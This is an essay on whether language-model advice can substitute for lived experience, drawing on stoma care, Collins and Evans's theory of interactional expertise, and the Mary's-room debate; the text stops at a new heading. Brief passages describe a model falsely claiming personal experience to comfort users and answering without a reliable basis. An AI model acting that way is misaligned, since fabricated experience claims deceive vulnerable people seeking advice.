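# Can a language model be trusted for advice that rests on lived experience?

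## What advice from experience contains, and what a language model has to go on

People who are grieving, giving up drink, living with a disability or preparing for a first serious climb often want advice from someone who has already been through it. Many now ask a language model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which developers train to produce language using very large amounts of text and now often images and sound. A language model has been through none of these things, but it has learned from what a great many people wrote about them. Whether that makes its advice trustworthy depends partly on what advice from experience contains.

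A stoma is a surgical opening in the abdomen through which the bowel or bladder empties into a bag stuck to the skin. Many sources call it an "ostomy". *Peer-Support Interventions for Self-Management in Adults Living with an Intestinal Ostomy* (Teixeira, Castilho and Marques, 2026) puts the number of people living with one in the United States at about a million. Someone just home from hospital with a new stoma might ask how to go back to work and to swimming.

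### Five parts of a good answer

A good answer from someone who has lived with a stoma for years combines facts about what usually happens, practical technique, a sense of what it is like, current local knowledge, and the adviser's standing as somebody who got through it. A listener hears all this as one piece of advice, but some parts can be written down much more fully than others.

Facts are the easiest part, and institutions have already written most of them down. According to the NHS's *Recovery and lifestyle changes after a colostomy*, recovery usually takes around eight weeks, with no heavy lifting in that time, and patients can return to work once they feel well enough and are comfortable looking after the stoma. In *Top 10 Stoma Myths Busted* (2025), the patient charity Colostomy UK corrects the belief that people can't swim with a stoma; the bags are waterproof. Surveys add what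 no patient could learn from a single case. *Patient Experience of Emergency Laparotomy* found that, among people who had jobs before emergency abdominal surgery, 38.1% were back at work within one to three months, while 40.5% could not resume their previous job. The odds of a change in employment were about four times as high for patients given a new stoma. A truthful account from someone who returned to the same job after ten weeks could therefore be a poor forecast for another patient.

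People who manage a stoma every day have more to offer on technique. Tasha (2020), in *Top Tips For Swimming When You Have a Stoma*, advises covering the bag's filter with the round sticker that comes in the box. She also suggests getting dressed afterwards in the disabled changing room, which will usually have a hand dryer or hairdryer, because a minute or two of drying lets the bag stay on. The United Ostomy Associations of America, a patient organisation, suggests a practice soak in the bath and passes on a nursing society's recommendation to give a new adhesive plate 12 hours to bond. Patients can go a long time without hearing such advice. One person interviewed for *A qualitative exploration of the psychosocial and financial outcomes for cancer survivors* eventually worked out that the skin wipes have to dry before the plate goes on, and bought a hairdryer, which solved a problem that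 hospital staff "had never mentioned".

Hairdryers also appear in the 65 YouTube videos about stoma care at home that *Identifying Strategies for Home Management of Ostomy Care* (Haughey, Neyens and colleagues, 2025) analysed. The 28 people who posted the videos showed how to build a crust of powder over sore skin, warm the adhesive, and slow the stoma's output before a bag change by eating marshmallows. A lot of technique is therefore public, though two people made almost half the videos. The narrators also warned that what works for them may not work for someone else. Another patient in the cancer survivors' interviews tried several bags and adhesives, and many tricks from nurses, before settling on just a spray and the bag. It is harder to write down which tricks suit a particular abdomen than to write down the tricks themselves, and some of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that people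 use it but have not put it into words, or cannot.

The line between what experts have not put into words and what they cannot may be moving. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) draws the conclusion in its title from an experiment in which a model wrote out the tacit knowledge of expert tutors from records of tutoring conversations. Novices then responded to students' mistakes after training either on guidance of this kind or on a framework that earlier researchers had drawn from interviews with the experts. However, tutoring happens in words, so a transcript holds nearly everything the tutor did, whereas it would leave out most of a bag change.

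Many people have described swimming with a stoma bag, and their accounts differ. One person quoted in *Psychosocial effects and quality of life after stoma surgery*, a synthesis of interview studies, said they could no longer run, swim or cycle. In the focus groups of *“Translational” Patient Education in Adult Cancer Patients with Entero-Urostomy and Their Caregivers*, one patient goes to the beach in a swimsuit and tells curious children that the bag is a dressing over a wound, while another will not go until they find the right swimsuit. Lynn Wolfson, quoted by the United Ostomy Associations of America, has two ostomies and swims in triathlons. Anyone can read these accounts and may still not know what it is like to get into a pool with a bag on. People with long experience tend to doubt that reading is enough. A patient in *Co‐Producing Evidence‐Based Care*, after nearly twenty years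 with a condition, spoke of small bodily signs that "a guideline doesn't cover".

Local knowledge would include which pool in town has a dryer that works, and whether the staff there make trouble for swimmers with an ostomy, as pool staff sometimes do. United Ostomy Associations of America's *Swimming Pool Discrimination* calls the improper refusal of these swimmers "a recurring issue" and sets out their rights under American law. The law is written down, but a person who swam at a particular pool last week and knows whether its lifeguards have heard of the law probably never wrote that down. A note from three years ago may be wrong by now.

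The remaining part is the adviser's standing as someone who has been through it. Over 100 volunteers answer Colostomy UK's helpline, and all of them have a stoma. A caller could get most of the facts elsewhere, but the volunteer is also evidence that people come through. Teixeira and colleagues offer one possible explanation of why this might help, the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory that people learn by observing credible role models. Facts alone do seem to leave a good deal of worry. *The Prevalence of Leakage, Peristomal Skin Complications*, a survey of people in their first year with a stoma, found that 57% had had no leak beyond the adhesive plate in the previous two weeks, yet 74% worried about leaks. Some of that worry was well founded, and the figures do not show that a peer would have eased the rest. But standing is the one part that writing cannot pass on to somebody else,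 because a person who copies the words "I got through it" is telling the truth only if they got through it too.

Some of the advice that comes from experience is already in writing. *Managing the Personal Side of Health* (Hartzler and Pratt, 2011) compared breast cancer advice from three patient message boards and two books by survivors with advice from an ask-the-doctor board and a popular book by a health professional. Personal matters such as home, work and family were the main topic in at least 26% of the threads or book sections from each patient source, but in at most 12% from each clinician source. On the patient boards, 18% of recommendations suggested something to do by telling a story of what the writer had done. The ask-the-doctor board had none of these. Patients' advice included details as specific as padding the car's shoulder belt after a mastectomy. All three patient boards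 were open to anyone without membership, so a language model's developers can easily collect this sort of text.

### Experience, knowledge and expertise

Lived experience is knowledge of a condition, event or practice gained by going through it. It does not by itself make someone a good adviser. Fréel, Hajj Assaf and colleagues, who work in global mental health and have lived experience themselves, argue in *Multiple hats, one truth* (2026) that it can become expertise only once the person has accepted it and made it part of who they are.

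Experiential knowledge is what a person knows from going through something and reflecting on it, rather than from study or training. Fréel and colleagues compare its holder to a tenant, who knows what living in a building is like in a way its architect does not. The sociologist Thomasina Borkman described this kind of knowledge in 1976 after studying self-help groups, but Halloy, Simon and Hejoaka (2022), in *Defining patient's experiential knowledge*, found that writers since then have rarely defined it carefully. The definition matters here because, as Dings and Strijbos (2025) point out in *Being in a position to know*, if experiential knowledge were only a stock of stories, the person who lived them would become superfluous once the stories were shared. A language model trained on such stories comes close to being a practical test of whether that happens.

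The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term "contributory expertise" for the ability, gained through practice, to do what practitioners of a domain do. Someone who changes their own bag every three days has this expertise.

Interactional expertise is fluency in the language of a practice, gained by talking with its practitioners. It doesn't require being able to do the practice. For example, a sociologist who has spent years among physicists can discuss their experiments without being able to run one. Collins and Evans conjecture that such a person could be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses only language, which *Expertise revisited I* (2016) calls the strong interactional hypothesis. CoLab's *Interactional Expertise* argues that Collins and Evans's version of interactional expertise is too narrow because it leaves out people who know a field well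 but do not sound like its traditional experts.

Reliance is also different from trust. Relying on a source means acting on the expectation that it will be right, as you might with a tide table. Trusting it means also expecting it to be honest, competent and answerable to you. The new swimmer can rely on a tip about filter stickers without trusting whoever passed it on, but accepting "you'll be fine, I was" requires trusting whoever says it.

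### How a language model comes to its answer

Developers first collect text such as web pages, books, news and scientific papers. The collection also includes patient forums, memoirs and video transcripts. Companies seldom publish the full list of sources, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a given forum is in it. A training program then feeds the text to the model piece by piece, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The program calculates a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose the text runs "before you swim, put the sticker over the" and the next word is "filter". The penalty is about 4.6 if the model gave "filter" a probability of 0.01, and about 0.7 if it gave 0.5. After each batch of text, the program adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the penalty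 would have been slightly smaller.

Over trillions of words, this leaves the model with many patterns in what people with stomas say and do, and occasionally with whole passages nearly word for word. The model loses most of the information about whose accounts a piece of advice came from, how many there were, and when and where they came from. Tasha's sticker and a manufacturer's sales copy end up in the same numbers. *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* gives the varying quality of online health information as a reason for testing what models produce from it.

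One advantage of forums over textbooks is that experienced members correct newcomers' mistakes. *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data* (2026) likens training on internet text to learning by watching such exchanges. The researchers trained small-scale test models on artificial examples in which an expert stepped in to correct a novice, and these models performed better in situations that an expert working alone would rarely get into. People with a new stoma get into many such situations. The experiment used a controlled task, though, so it doesn't show that models learn this way from health forums.

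In a further round of training, people write model answers or compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers typically use these comparisons to train a second system to predict the ratings, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Many ratings now come from other models that follow written guidelines, and some tasks use an automatic check instead. This training does a lot to make answers clear, polite and apparently caring. But a rater without a stoma can more easily judge whether an answer about swimming is kind and agrees with published guidance than whether the hairdryer trick works.

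Some products also search the web before answering and give the model the pages they find along with the question. Search helps with anything recent, and it can restore some provenance by letting the answer link to its source. It cannot find what nobody has written down, which includes much of the local knowledge.

A language model has no body or life history of its own, but it has information about other people's. *Shaping and shifting schemas on supervised injectable opioid treatment* draws on a distinction between "embodied" knowledge, which comes from one's own body, and "empathetic" knowledge, which comes from close emotional ties with people going through something. It also counts what people learn by talking with and observing others as experiential knowledge. In this sense, a husband who has changed his wife's bag for a year has second-hand knowledge. The model's knowledge is also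 second-hand and comes from far more people, but the model has never helped any of them with a bag.

### Three questions that people run together

"Can I trust it?" usually combines three questions: whether the advice is correct, whether the user can tell if it is, and whether the adviser is honest about what the advice rests on. The answer can be yes to one and no to another.

In *Exploring ChatGPT effectiveness in addressing direct patient queries on colorectal cancer screening*, ten people eligible for bowel cancer screening in Italy each wrote four questions for ChatGPT-4o. Five senior experts rated the answers' accuracy at an average of 4.1 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 1.0, so some ratings must have been well below the average. The ten people rated every answer trustworthy. Their confidence had some basis, since the answers were mostly good, but their ratings didn't distinguish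 the weaker answers from the better ones.

Whether advice is honest is also separate from whether it is correct. Suppose a model replies to the swimmer, "When I first went back to the pool, I put the sticker over the filter." The tip is right, and the swimmer can check it against the box the bags came in. But the sentence is false because it is an experience claim, a statement that presents advice as coming from the speaker's own life, and the model has no such life. A human adviser can be honest but wrong. Tasha assures readers, no doubt sincerely, that nobody will see the bag, but one of the focus-group patients said that the plate does show in a swimsuit.

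No single kind of evidence covers all three questions. Theories of expertise can predict what someone who talks fluently about a practice without having done it should be able to do, and what would count against the idea, but they can't establish whether a particular model can do it. Imitation games test whether a judge who questions a real member of a group and a pretender, using only text, can tell which is which. A pretender who passes may still give bad advice, and passing is hardly evidence of honesty, since the game requires pretending. Researchers can also measure how closely a model's descriptions of bodily sensations, or of a group's opinions, match what people report. These comparisons show where there are gaps in what the model learned from text, but such gaps don't necessarily make its practical advice worse.

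Trials of human peer support can show what lived experience adds, but only if the comparison group gets the same time and attention from someone without the experience. These trials don't test models directly. Side-by-side comparisons of written answers do, and they can show which answers raters find more accurate or more comforting. Finding out whether the advice helped in practice requires asking people who acted on it. Interviews and incident reports can reveal harms that no experimenter thought to test for, but not how common those harms are, because nobody counts the conversations that ended well.

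## The theory that talk alone can teach a practice

Collins and Evans developed their theory of expertise partly to explain how people can understand work they have never done. It is probably the best theoretical reason to think a language model could give good advice on living with a stoma or staying sober. But Collins has spent the past few years arguing that language models do not qualify.

### From a community's way of life to one fluent outsider

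Collins and Evans begin their argument with the idea, drawn from the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and Peter Winch, that a group's way of understanding the world comes from what its members do and how they talk together. Wittgenstein called this way of understanding a form of life. For example, climbers have a word for a hold that works only if you lean away from it, because they have to use such holds that way. People who had never climbed would have no use for the word.

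According to the "separation principle" in *Expertise revisited I*, a community needs both the practice and the language, but one individual can come to understand the practice through the language alone. Understanding here means being able to answer questions, hold a conversation and make technical judgements as well as practitioners do. It doesn't include being able to do the activity, and nobody learns to ride a bicycle by discussing bicycles. This kind of understanding is nearly enough for giving advice, because the new swimmer wants somebody's judgement about bags and pools and will do the swimming without help.

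Collins and Evans use "language" to mean conversation among practitioners, which they think carries tacit knowledge as well as facts. A newcomer learns a good deal from what practitioners choose to mention and what they leave out, so reading the textbooks would not be enough.

In *Interactional Imogen*, Collins (2020) supports the principle by arguing from how specialists work together. On a large physics project, each specialist can do one job, or perhaps two, but can coordinate with people who do the other jobs because they all share a language. Each specialist can therefore talk about most of the project's work but not do it, and an outsider who has learned the language lacks perhaps one practical skill that a given insider has. Technical managers and coaches who never played the sport are in much the same position as this outsider, and people take their advice every day.

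The strongest form of the principle is the strong interactional hypothesis, which holds that a fluent outsider could pass for a practitioner in words alone. Collins and Evans call it a bold conjecture and admit that they did not really believe it when they began running tests with blind people. The hypothesis is hard to confirm or refute, because someone who fails such a test may never have had a full chance to learn the language, and someone who passes may have picked up part of their understanding by doing or watching. A language model removes most of the second doubt, since nobody thinks it learned by doing.

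The standard of fluency is high. Collins spent years among the physicists who built LIGO, a detector of gravitational waves (tiny ripples in space and time), and in 2000 he argued heatedly with its director, Barry Barish. Barish maintained that a 40-metre prototype had already got the noise low enough, so a detector a hundred times longer would gain the remaining sensitivity from its length. Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", an arrangement that the full-size detector would need. It hadn't, and Barish agreed that a different arrangement could bring noise of its own, though only of a kind he thought boring. In the annotated transcript, Collins stops just before his question and invites readers to work out what he is about to ask. He warns that a clear explanation leaves people feeling that they understand when they could not continue the argument. Advisers face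 a similar test, because they often have to know what to ask next.

The theory also requires outsiders to keep in regular contact with the talk of people who do the work. People who only talk about a practice could never have created its language, and Collins and Evans suggest that they could not maintain it alone either. They call interactional expertise "parasitical" because, without that contact, the outsider's command of the language would fade or become distorted. They offer this as an idea that still needs testing.

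### Madeleine and the argument about bodies

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s that computers could not be intelligent without bodies. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat answered with the case of Madeleine, whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks wrote about in 1985. She had been blind and almost totally disabled from birth, yet she spoke fluently, having learned through long conversations with her carers.

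Collins agreed with Lenat about bodies. Wittgenstein had remarked that if a lion could speak we would not understand it, and Collins thought this was because most of the lion's friends have lions' bodies and interests. He thought a cub that was able to learn speech and grew up among people would learn to talk about chairs, even though its legs are the wrong shape for sitting on one. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) argued that a language depends on the bodies of the community that speaks it, but that an individual in that community can learn the language without having such a body.

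Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, replied that Collins had misunderstood embodiment and had stretched his category so far that activists, sociologists, critics and journalists all counted as knowing the same sort of thing. In *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), Selinger granted that Collins's evidence about learning through language was valuable. But he argued that Madeleine did have a body in the sense that matters, because she could tell up from down and front from back, and felt the pull of gravity. Dreyfus went further and held that nobody could coach a sport well without having played it at the highest level, which is hard to reconcile with the good coaches who never did.

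Collins has since qualified his position. *Expertise revisited I* concedes in a footnote that the strong hypothesis needs modifying, because some conditions people are born with affect early brain development. By 2020 Collins considered his use of Madeleine against Dreyfus "over-hasty". Cats and dogs grow up surrounded by human talk and never learn to speak. Madeleine could learn because she had a human brain, which evolved along with human bodies. Computers lack such a brain, and those without robotic parts also lack the general sense of up, down and movement that Selinger had in mind. Collins left open whether a machine could manage without these. He thought that if engineers built something that worked like a human brain, immersion in talk would be enough to teach it any human practice language.

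Collins wrote that before ChatGPT appeared. Whatever a language model has in place of a brain is plainly good enough for fluency, so on Collins's version of the theory, the lack of a body no longer seems to prevent a model from learning a practice through talk.

Selinger also suggested that people with bodies extrapolate from things they have done to things they haven't, an argument that may matter more for advice. Collins answered that if this worked without limit, anyone who could do anything would understand everything. His answer shows that extrapolation has limits, but people may still rely on it. Somebody who has never had a stoma has probably had a wet plaster peel off and felt stared at in a changing room. When they learn how people with stomas talk, they can connect it to those memories, whereas a model can connect it only to other things it has learned from recordings and text.

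### Sounding like a member

Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, raised a different objection to the theory, that Collins and Evans put too much weight on whether an outsider could pass as a practitioner. Their main example is the AIDS activists who learned the language of medical research from researchers and then got the rules of drug trials changed. Researchers assumed that they had to show a drug was safe before doctors could prescribe it. The activists pointed out that for people with a fatal disease and no other treatment, a drug with serious side effects could do less harm than no drug. The activists probably would not have passed as researchers, because they openly criticized the medical establishment and many of them did not talk like academics. Collins did pass as a physicist, but he has a doctorate and a university post, like the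 people he was imitating.

Plaisance and Kennedy therefore prefer a looser definition that Collins and Evans used in 2002, which requires enough expertise to "interact interestingly" with practitioners. They quote Selinger and Mix's test that both sides should come away from a conversation seeing that some assumption needs rethinking.

Collins and Evans replied that they had never made passing a requirement. Most of their experiments compare groups and so cannot certify any individual. They also thought the looser definition would let in too many people, such as the parents who became convinced that the MMR vaccine (against measles, mumps and rubella) had caused their child's autism. These parents had vivid experience and an enormous stake, but neither enabled them to judge what had caused the symptoms. Collins and Evans would rather ask how long someone has spent talking with the specialists,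 and whether they can tell which publications the specialists take seriously. In 1996, for example, the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking his earlier claims to have detected gravitational waves with bursts of gamma rays, but other specialists in gravitational waves ignored it.

The reply is persuasive about vaccines but less so about the activists, whose best argument was about which risks a dying person should be free to take. Collins and Evans do allow for this in another way, saying that citizens who improve a technical decision have usually brought contributory expertise of their own. A parent of an autistic child has that kind of expertise in raising the child, but no special insight into vaccine safety.

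With lived experience, the patient is the practitioner, and the outsider is the model or, quite often, the doctor. Plaisance and Kennedy's point then becomes a reason not to judge a model's advice by how much it sounds like a patient's. A model that sounds exactly like a regular on a stoma forum could have learned the regulars' mistakes along with their way of talking, while another that writes like a hospital leaflet might have better judgement.

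A reviewer of Collins and Evans's 2007 book for American Scientist (2008) found a more general gap in the theory. It offers a way to classify expertise, but no way for a patient to decide which experts to trust in a given case or how much fluency is enough.

### Collins's objection: nobody brought the model up

Collins's main objection to language models, in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), concerns upbringing. He divides human learning into three stages. At home, small children learn to speak and acquire moral concepts. At school, they learn to write and are introduced to early technical ideas. Some later learn a specialist language and its skills in higher education or an apprenticeship. A language model starts most of the way through the second stage, and it learns from the internet instead of from people who know it personally.

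According to Collins, this leaves the model without a sense of truth. Parents call a rattle a rattle every time, and he speculates that children get their first idea of truth from this consistency. Families and research groups both restrict what a newcomer hears, whereas the internet contains every possible opinion. He imagines a baby born able to read, with the whole internet and no family. Although the baby would be conscious, he thinks it would not form a stable picture of the world. When Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, it produced a convincing list of six books credited to him, but one title had a mistake in it, one book apparently did not exist, and two were altered versions of other people's books. On this account, the later training in which people rate a model's answers is an attempt to supply an upbringing after the fact.

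The claim that a language model simply works out probabilities over everybody's opinions now looks weaker. People learn more from watching others interact if they can tell who is the expert, and *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data* reports that something similar holds for small language models. Collins's own later work also contains evidence that fits the claim poorly. For *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), Collins and Thorne asked 18 models in April 2025 whether vaccines cause autism. All 18 said no, even though many people online say yes, including many parents writing from experience. Collins and Thorne attribute this either to the state of the written evidence or to developers who corrected the models by hand. Under either explanation, a worried parent gets the right answer, which matters more to them than how the model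 reached it.

The objection is stronger for honesty. A child who lies about a grandmother's death to get out of homework learns from other people's reactions that this was wrong. A model that writes "when my son was diagnosed" to comfort a stranger has at most had a rater score the answer lower, and a rater who found it warm might have scored it higher.

Collins doesn't claim that the problem is permanent. He thinks that to overcome it, a machine would need something like a childhood, with speech and the ability to recognise objects, and that both abilities are now within reach of the technology.

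Collins, Thorne, Evans and Paul Newbury have since expanded the objection into a list of 13 kinds of failure. Their June 2026 paper, as described in Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), traces these failures mainly to where models get their information. Three are failures of reflexivity, meaning that the model does not examine the basis for what it says. Four arise from how models interact with people, and six are simple technical mistakes.

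The failures of reflexivity matter most for advice. People learn from an early age, partly in classrooms, to judge when they have enough evidence to answer and when to admit that they don't know. The researchers say that models have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not they have a reliable basis. The narrators of home stoma videos who warned that their tricks might not suit everybody showed the reflexivity that the researchers find missing in models. A model can produce the same warning, but it may attach it equally to advice that works for nearly everyone and to advice that worked once for one person.

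The paper gives an example of each kind of failure, which shows that the failure happens but not how often. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) offers some independent support. It cites research suggesting that when models improve their answers by "reflecting", much of the gain comes from outside signals such as tests, retrieved documents or a notice that something is wrong. Swimmers with a new stoma can seldom give the model such a signal, because they don't know which part of the answer is wrong.

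### What physicists tell each other

In their other 2026 paper, Collins and Thorne claim more specifically that models have access to what people write but not to much of what they say. Collins once sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard design of their detectors. One called it "professionally done", but none intended to follow it up. Collins drew on their answers and his own knowledge of the field to list eight reasons for ignoring it.

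He supplied the first himself, which was that training steers physicists' attention towards some work and away from the rest. The physicists gave the other seven. The style seemed off. They had never heard of the journal or the author, and had never seen this article or similar ones by him. The author had little record of scientific achievement. The journal and the paper drew on the same small circle of authors and citations. And the argument looked like a typical crank attack on relativity, a cause long out of date.

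Physicists learn to make these judgements mostly in conversation, within small groups that outsiders can't easily join. But several of the grounds for them are partly recorded in writing, and a model with web search could look up the journal, the author's record and the pattern of citations. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might arrive at similar criteria by chance this way, but they think physicists would be uneasy about substituting statistics for judgement, since a rule that rejects anything unusual would also reject anything new. One of the physicists mentioned the risk of missing an unknown Einstein. Collins and Thorne do not report trying the obvious test of giving the fringe paper to a model.

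Their example of know-how that people pass on before they write it down comes from building an early type of gas laser. Scientists who built one from the circuit diagram naturally stood its heavy capacitor, about the size of a car battery, on the bench, and the laser didn't work. People who had spent time with a group that had a working laser copied that group's arrangement, mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the top electrode, and their lasers might work. The frame kept a connecting lead short, which lowered its inductance (its resistance to sudden changes in current). A builder could copy the arrangement without knowing this. The reason became widely understood and was written down only later.

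Stoma care also has many details that, like the position of the laser's capacitor, are easy to leave out of an explanation. One patient worked out that skin wipes have to dry before the plate goes on, a step the staff had not mentioned, perhaps because it seemed too obvious. Pictures may help with this problem. A photograph of the working laser would have shown where the capacitor went, even if nobody in the picture could explain it. Models can learn from pictures too, and people film themselves changing their bags.

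### Two claims that stand or fall separately

Collins and Thorne conclude that models have become better than people at "librarianship" but cannot do original thinking, and that models seem to get cleverer only because people keep writing more down.

Mathematical results from 2026 have made that conclusion out of date. In December the LessWrong writer djbinder, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the answers were not already in any library. Collins and Thorne make an exception for what they call "hypernormal" sciences, where everyone agrees on the procedures and progress means solving set puzzles with enough time and money. Mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof, but problems that had gone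 unsolved for decades required more than time and money.

Collins and Thorne's own experiment on originality also used models that are now more than a year and a half old. It is based on the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three boxes and the host opens another to reveal a goat. A contestant who wants the car, which is in one of the two remaining boxes, does better to switch. In April 2025 Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse. All 20 models they asked recommended switching without considering that a survivor might prefer the goat, a possibility that all ten people who gave usable answers considered. The result is striking, but Collins and Thorne themselves expected later models to do better once people had discussed the puzzle online. That prediction makes their theory difficult to refute, because they can attribute any later success to new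 text or to correction by hand. They also report one success they can't explain, in which ChatGPT perfectly handled a version Collins invented where the goats leave droppings on the way into their boxes.

The experiment does illustrate a risk for people who want advice. When many texts give the same answer to a familiar question, a model may repeat that answer even if a detail has changed the question. Collins and Thorne call this "overshadowing". For example, someone who writes that their father has died and that they feel mostly relief is asking a different question from the usual one about grief. A person who had felt the same relief would probably notice the difference.

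The mathematical results don't refute the claim about unwritten talk. A proof contains everything a reader needs to check it, and a computer can do the checking, so a model can find a new proof without hearing mathematicians talk informally. But it can't work out by reasoning alone what the members of a support group said to each other at a meeting.

### Whether peer forums count as talk

The obvious reply to Collins and Thorne about lived experience is that many people now write much as they talk. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages as conversation only between people who have already got to know each other face to face. By that rule, most patient forum posts aren't conversation, because the members may never meet.

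The rule seems too strict here. The relevant part of the laser story is that physicists passed on know-how before anyone had explained it or thought it worth publishing, and forum members do this constantly. One person asks a question, another replies with what they did, and a third says it went badly wrong for them. Physicists could have that conversation in person, but someone with a new stoma may not know anyone else who has one, so their first conversation about it may be with strangers online. Anyone could read the breast cancer boards that Hartzler and Pratt studied.

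Forums therefore weaken Collins and Thorne's claim a good deal, but forum users, like physicists, also know some things about each other that are harder to recover. Regulars learn who has had a stoma for ten years and who posts only to recommend one brand of powder. Replies, or the lack of them, show some of this, but a model's training preserves advice better than the reputation of the person who gave it. A whole forum can also be sincere, experienced and wrong about a cause, as the MMR parents were.

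Several kinds of peer knowledge probably still go unwritten. People don't describe what everyone present can see, such as how hard an experienced person presses on the plate. They tend to keep their opinions of a named surgeon, sponsor or mountain guide for private conversation, because a public post could cause trouble. Some people never post, and others stop once they are well or too ill to write, so forums may overrepresent people whose difficulties lasted. Shameful subjects are less of a gap than they might seem, since it can be easier to admit to a relapse under a false name than in person.

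Other advice can't be written down as a general rule. A climbing partner who watches a beginner tie in and says "not this one, not yet" is judging that beginner on that day. The beginner could describe the knot to a model or send a photograph, but would first have to suspect that something was wrong with the knot.

Some unwritten talk could reach models through recordings. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* suggests that organisations could draw out their experts' tacit knowledge from customer chats and meeting logs, if the model is capable enough and sees enough of what the experts did, but its evidence comes only from mathematics tutoring. A stoma charity could in principle do the same with calls to its helpline, if callers agreed. Collins and Thorne accept that speech may soon become a regular source for models, but they think this is dangerous because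 nobody would control whose talk was included the way a research group controls its membership. In peer support, callers who know they are being recorded may also say less.

If fluency is parasitic, as Collins and Evans suggest, a model's advice about living with a stoma depends on people with stomas continuing to write to each other. Its knowledge of how they live dates from its last training, apart from whatever it can find through search, and both sources rely on that writing. If enough of them ask a model instead, the first person to discover that a new bag leaks in salt water may tell only the model, and the next swimmer who asks will get advice about the old bag.

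## Philosophical arguments about what experience gives an adviser

Even if people with stomas kept writing to each other and a model learned from all of it, the model might still lack something that a good adviser needs. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about a person in nearly the same position, although their example concerns colour.

### Mary and the ripe tomato

Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, describes Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and television she has learned every physical fact about the world, including what happens in people's brains when they look at tomatoes. When she gets out and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson used the case to argue against physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical. Mary knows everything physical about other people before her release,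 yet she learns something more about them when she gets out. Jackson concludes that a physical account leaves out some truths about people.

Jackson stressed that Mary's discovery is about other people. She realises that her friends had been seeing something all along that she knew nothing about. A woman whose husband dies may think the same about a friend widowed years earlier.

Jackson later decided, in *Postscript on Qualia*, that the argument fails because someone who knew enough about the physical world could in principle deduce what red is like. No adviser knows that much, so it still matters in practice what Mary gains and whether she could pass it on to somebody still in the room.

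The philosopher David Lewis thought that a new experience gives a person abilities. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), he uses the example of Vegemite, a salty Australian spread made from yeast. People who have tasted it can recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), he adds the ability to remember the taste.

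Lewis compares people to a machine with two parts. One is a "smart data bank", which stores what people tell it, reasons with it and answers questions. The other makes a template of any pattern it meets and uses the template to recognise that pattern later. Lewis sees no reason to expect such a machine to make a template from a description alone. If it has a full description but no template, it lacks an ability but not information, or at most it has the information in a form it can't use. The data bank resembles a language model that has only read about something, though Lewis described it decades before today's models.

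Jackson replied with a further story, in which Mary once heard a lecture about whether anyone can know other people's minds. After seeing the tomato, she wonders whether she really knows more about other people's experiences or is making "a wild generalization from one case". Her abilities stay the same while she wonders, so she must be wondering about a fact. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* adds that equating Mary's new knowledge with abilities does not settle whether she also learned facts.

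Other philosophers say that Mary gains acquaintance. On Earl Conee's version, which Cath (2024) discusses in *Knowing What It Is Like*, a person becomes acquainted with an experience just by having and noticing it. Grzankowski and Tye, in *What Acquaintance Teaches*, combine two of the answers. They say Mary has to know a fact, and her knowledge has to be connected in the right way to her own acquaintance with red.

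Whichever account is right, Mary can't give someone else what she gained from seeing red by describing it. People don't acquire the abilities Lewis describes through lessons, and they don't become acquainted with red by hearing about it. If Mary learned a fact, she couldn't learn it from a lifetime of books. A peer with a stoma therefore can't pass on this kind of knowledge through description any more than a model can.

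A peer can draw on the experience while deciding what to say, however, which could matter a good deal. If the new swimmer asks about something nobody has written about, such as whether the bag feels different in cold water, a peer can remember or imagine the feeling, while a model has to work out an answer from what people wrote about similar things. But a peer who says "I know exactly how you feel" is also generalizing from one case, as Mary does.

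### What a listener can learn from a description

People write and buy many books about what an experience is like, which is odd if descriptions can't convey it. *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony* (Cath, 2018) gives the example of *What It Is Like to Go to War*, which the veteran Karl Marlantes wrote partly for young people who might soon fight. Cath responds to the puzzle by distinguishing three grades of knowledge. People with gold-standard knowledge understand how war feels from attending to their own experience of it. People with silver-standard knowledge draw on their own experiences that resemble war in relevant ways. People with bronze-standard knowledge know truths about how war feels without drawing on any such experience.

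Reading can supply bronze directly and help a reader reach silver. Cath imagines an ambulance officer who has dealt with badly injured and sometimes violent people. She could learn from a veteran's book which parts of that experience resemble combat, and use her memories of them to imagine the rest.

The grades don't always match how well someone can imagine something. A person who has looked around a room many times but cannot form mental images may imagine it less well than someone with a good visual imagination who has only seen a photograph. Cath also allows that some simple experiences, perhaps including seeing red, may share nothing with any other experience that could serve as a starting point for imagining them. Words can still convey something about these experiences. Jackson accepted that a lecture could tell Mary that yellow looks nearly as different from blue as white does from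 black.

A model that has only learned from accounts of life with a stoma has bronze-standard knowledge at best. Whether the swimmer reaches the silver standard depends on the swimmer's memories, not the adviser's. A model can ask the swimmer about similar experiences and say which parts of the comparison hold, according to people who have had both experiences. A peer can do this too, if they ask before describing their own first swim.

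### Choosing something that will change you

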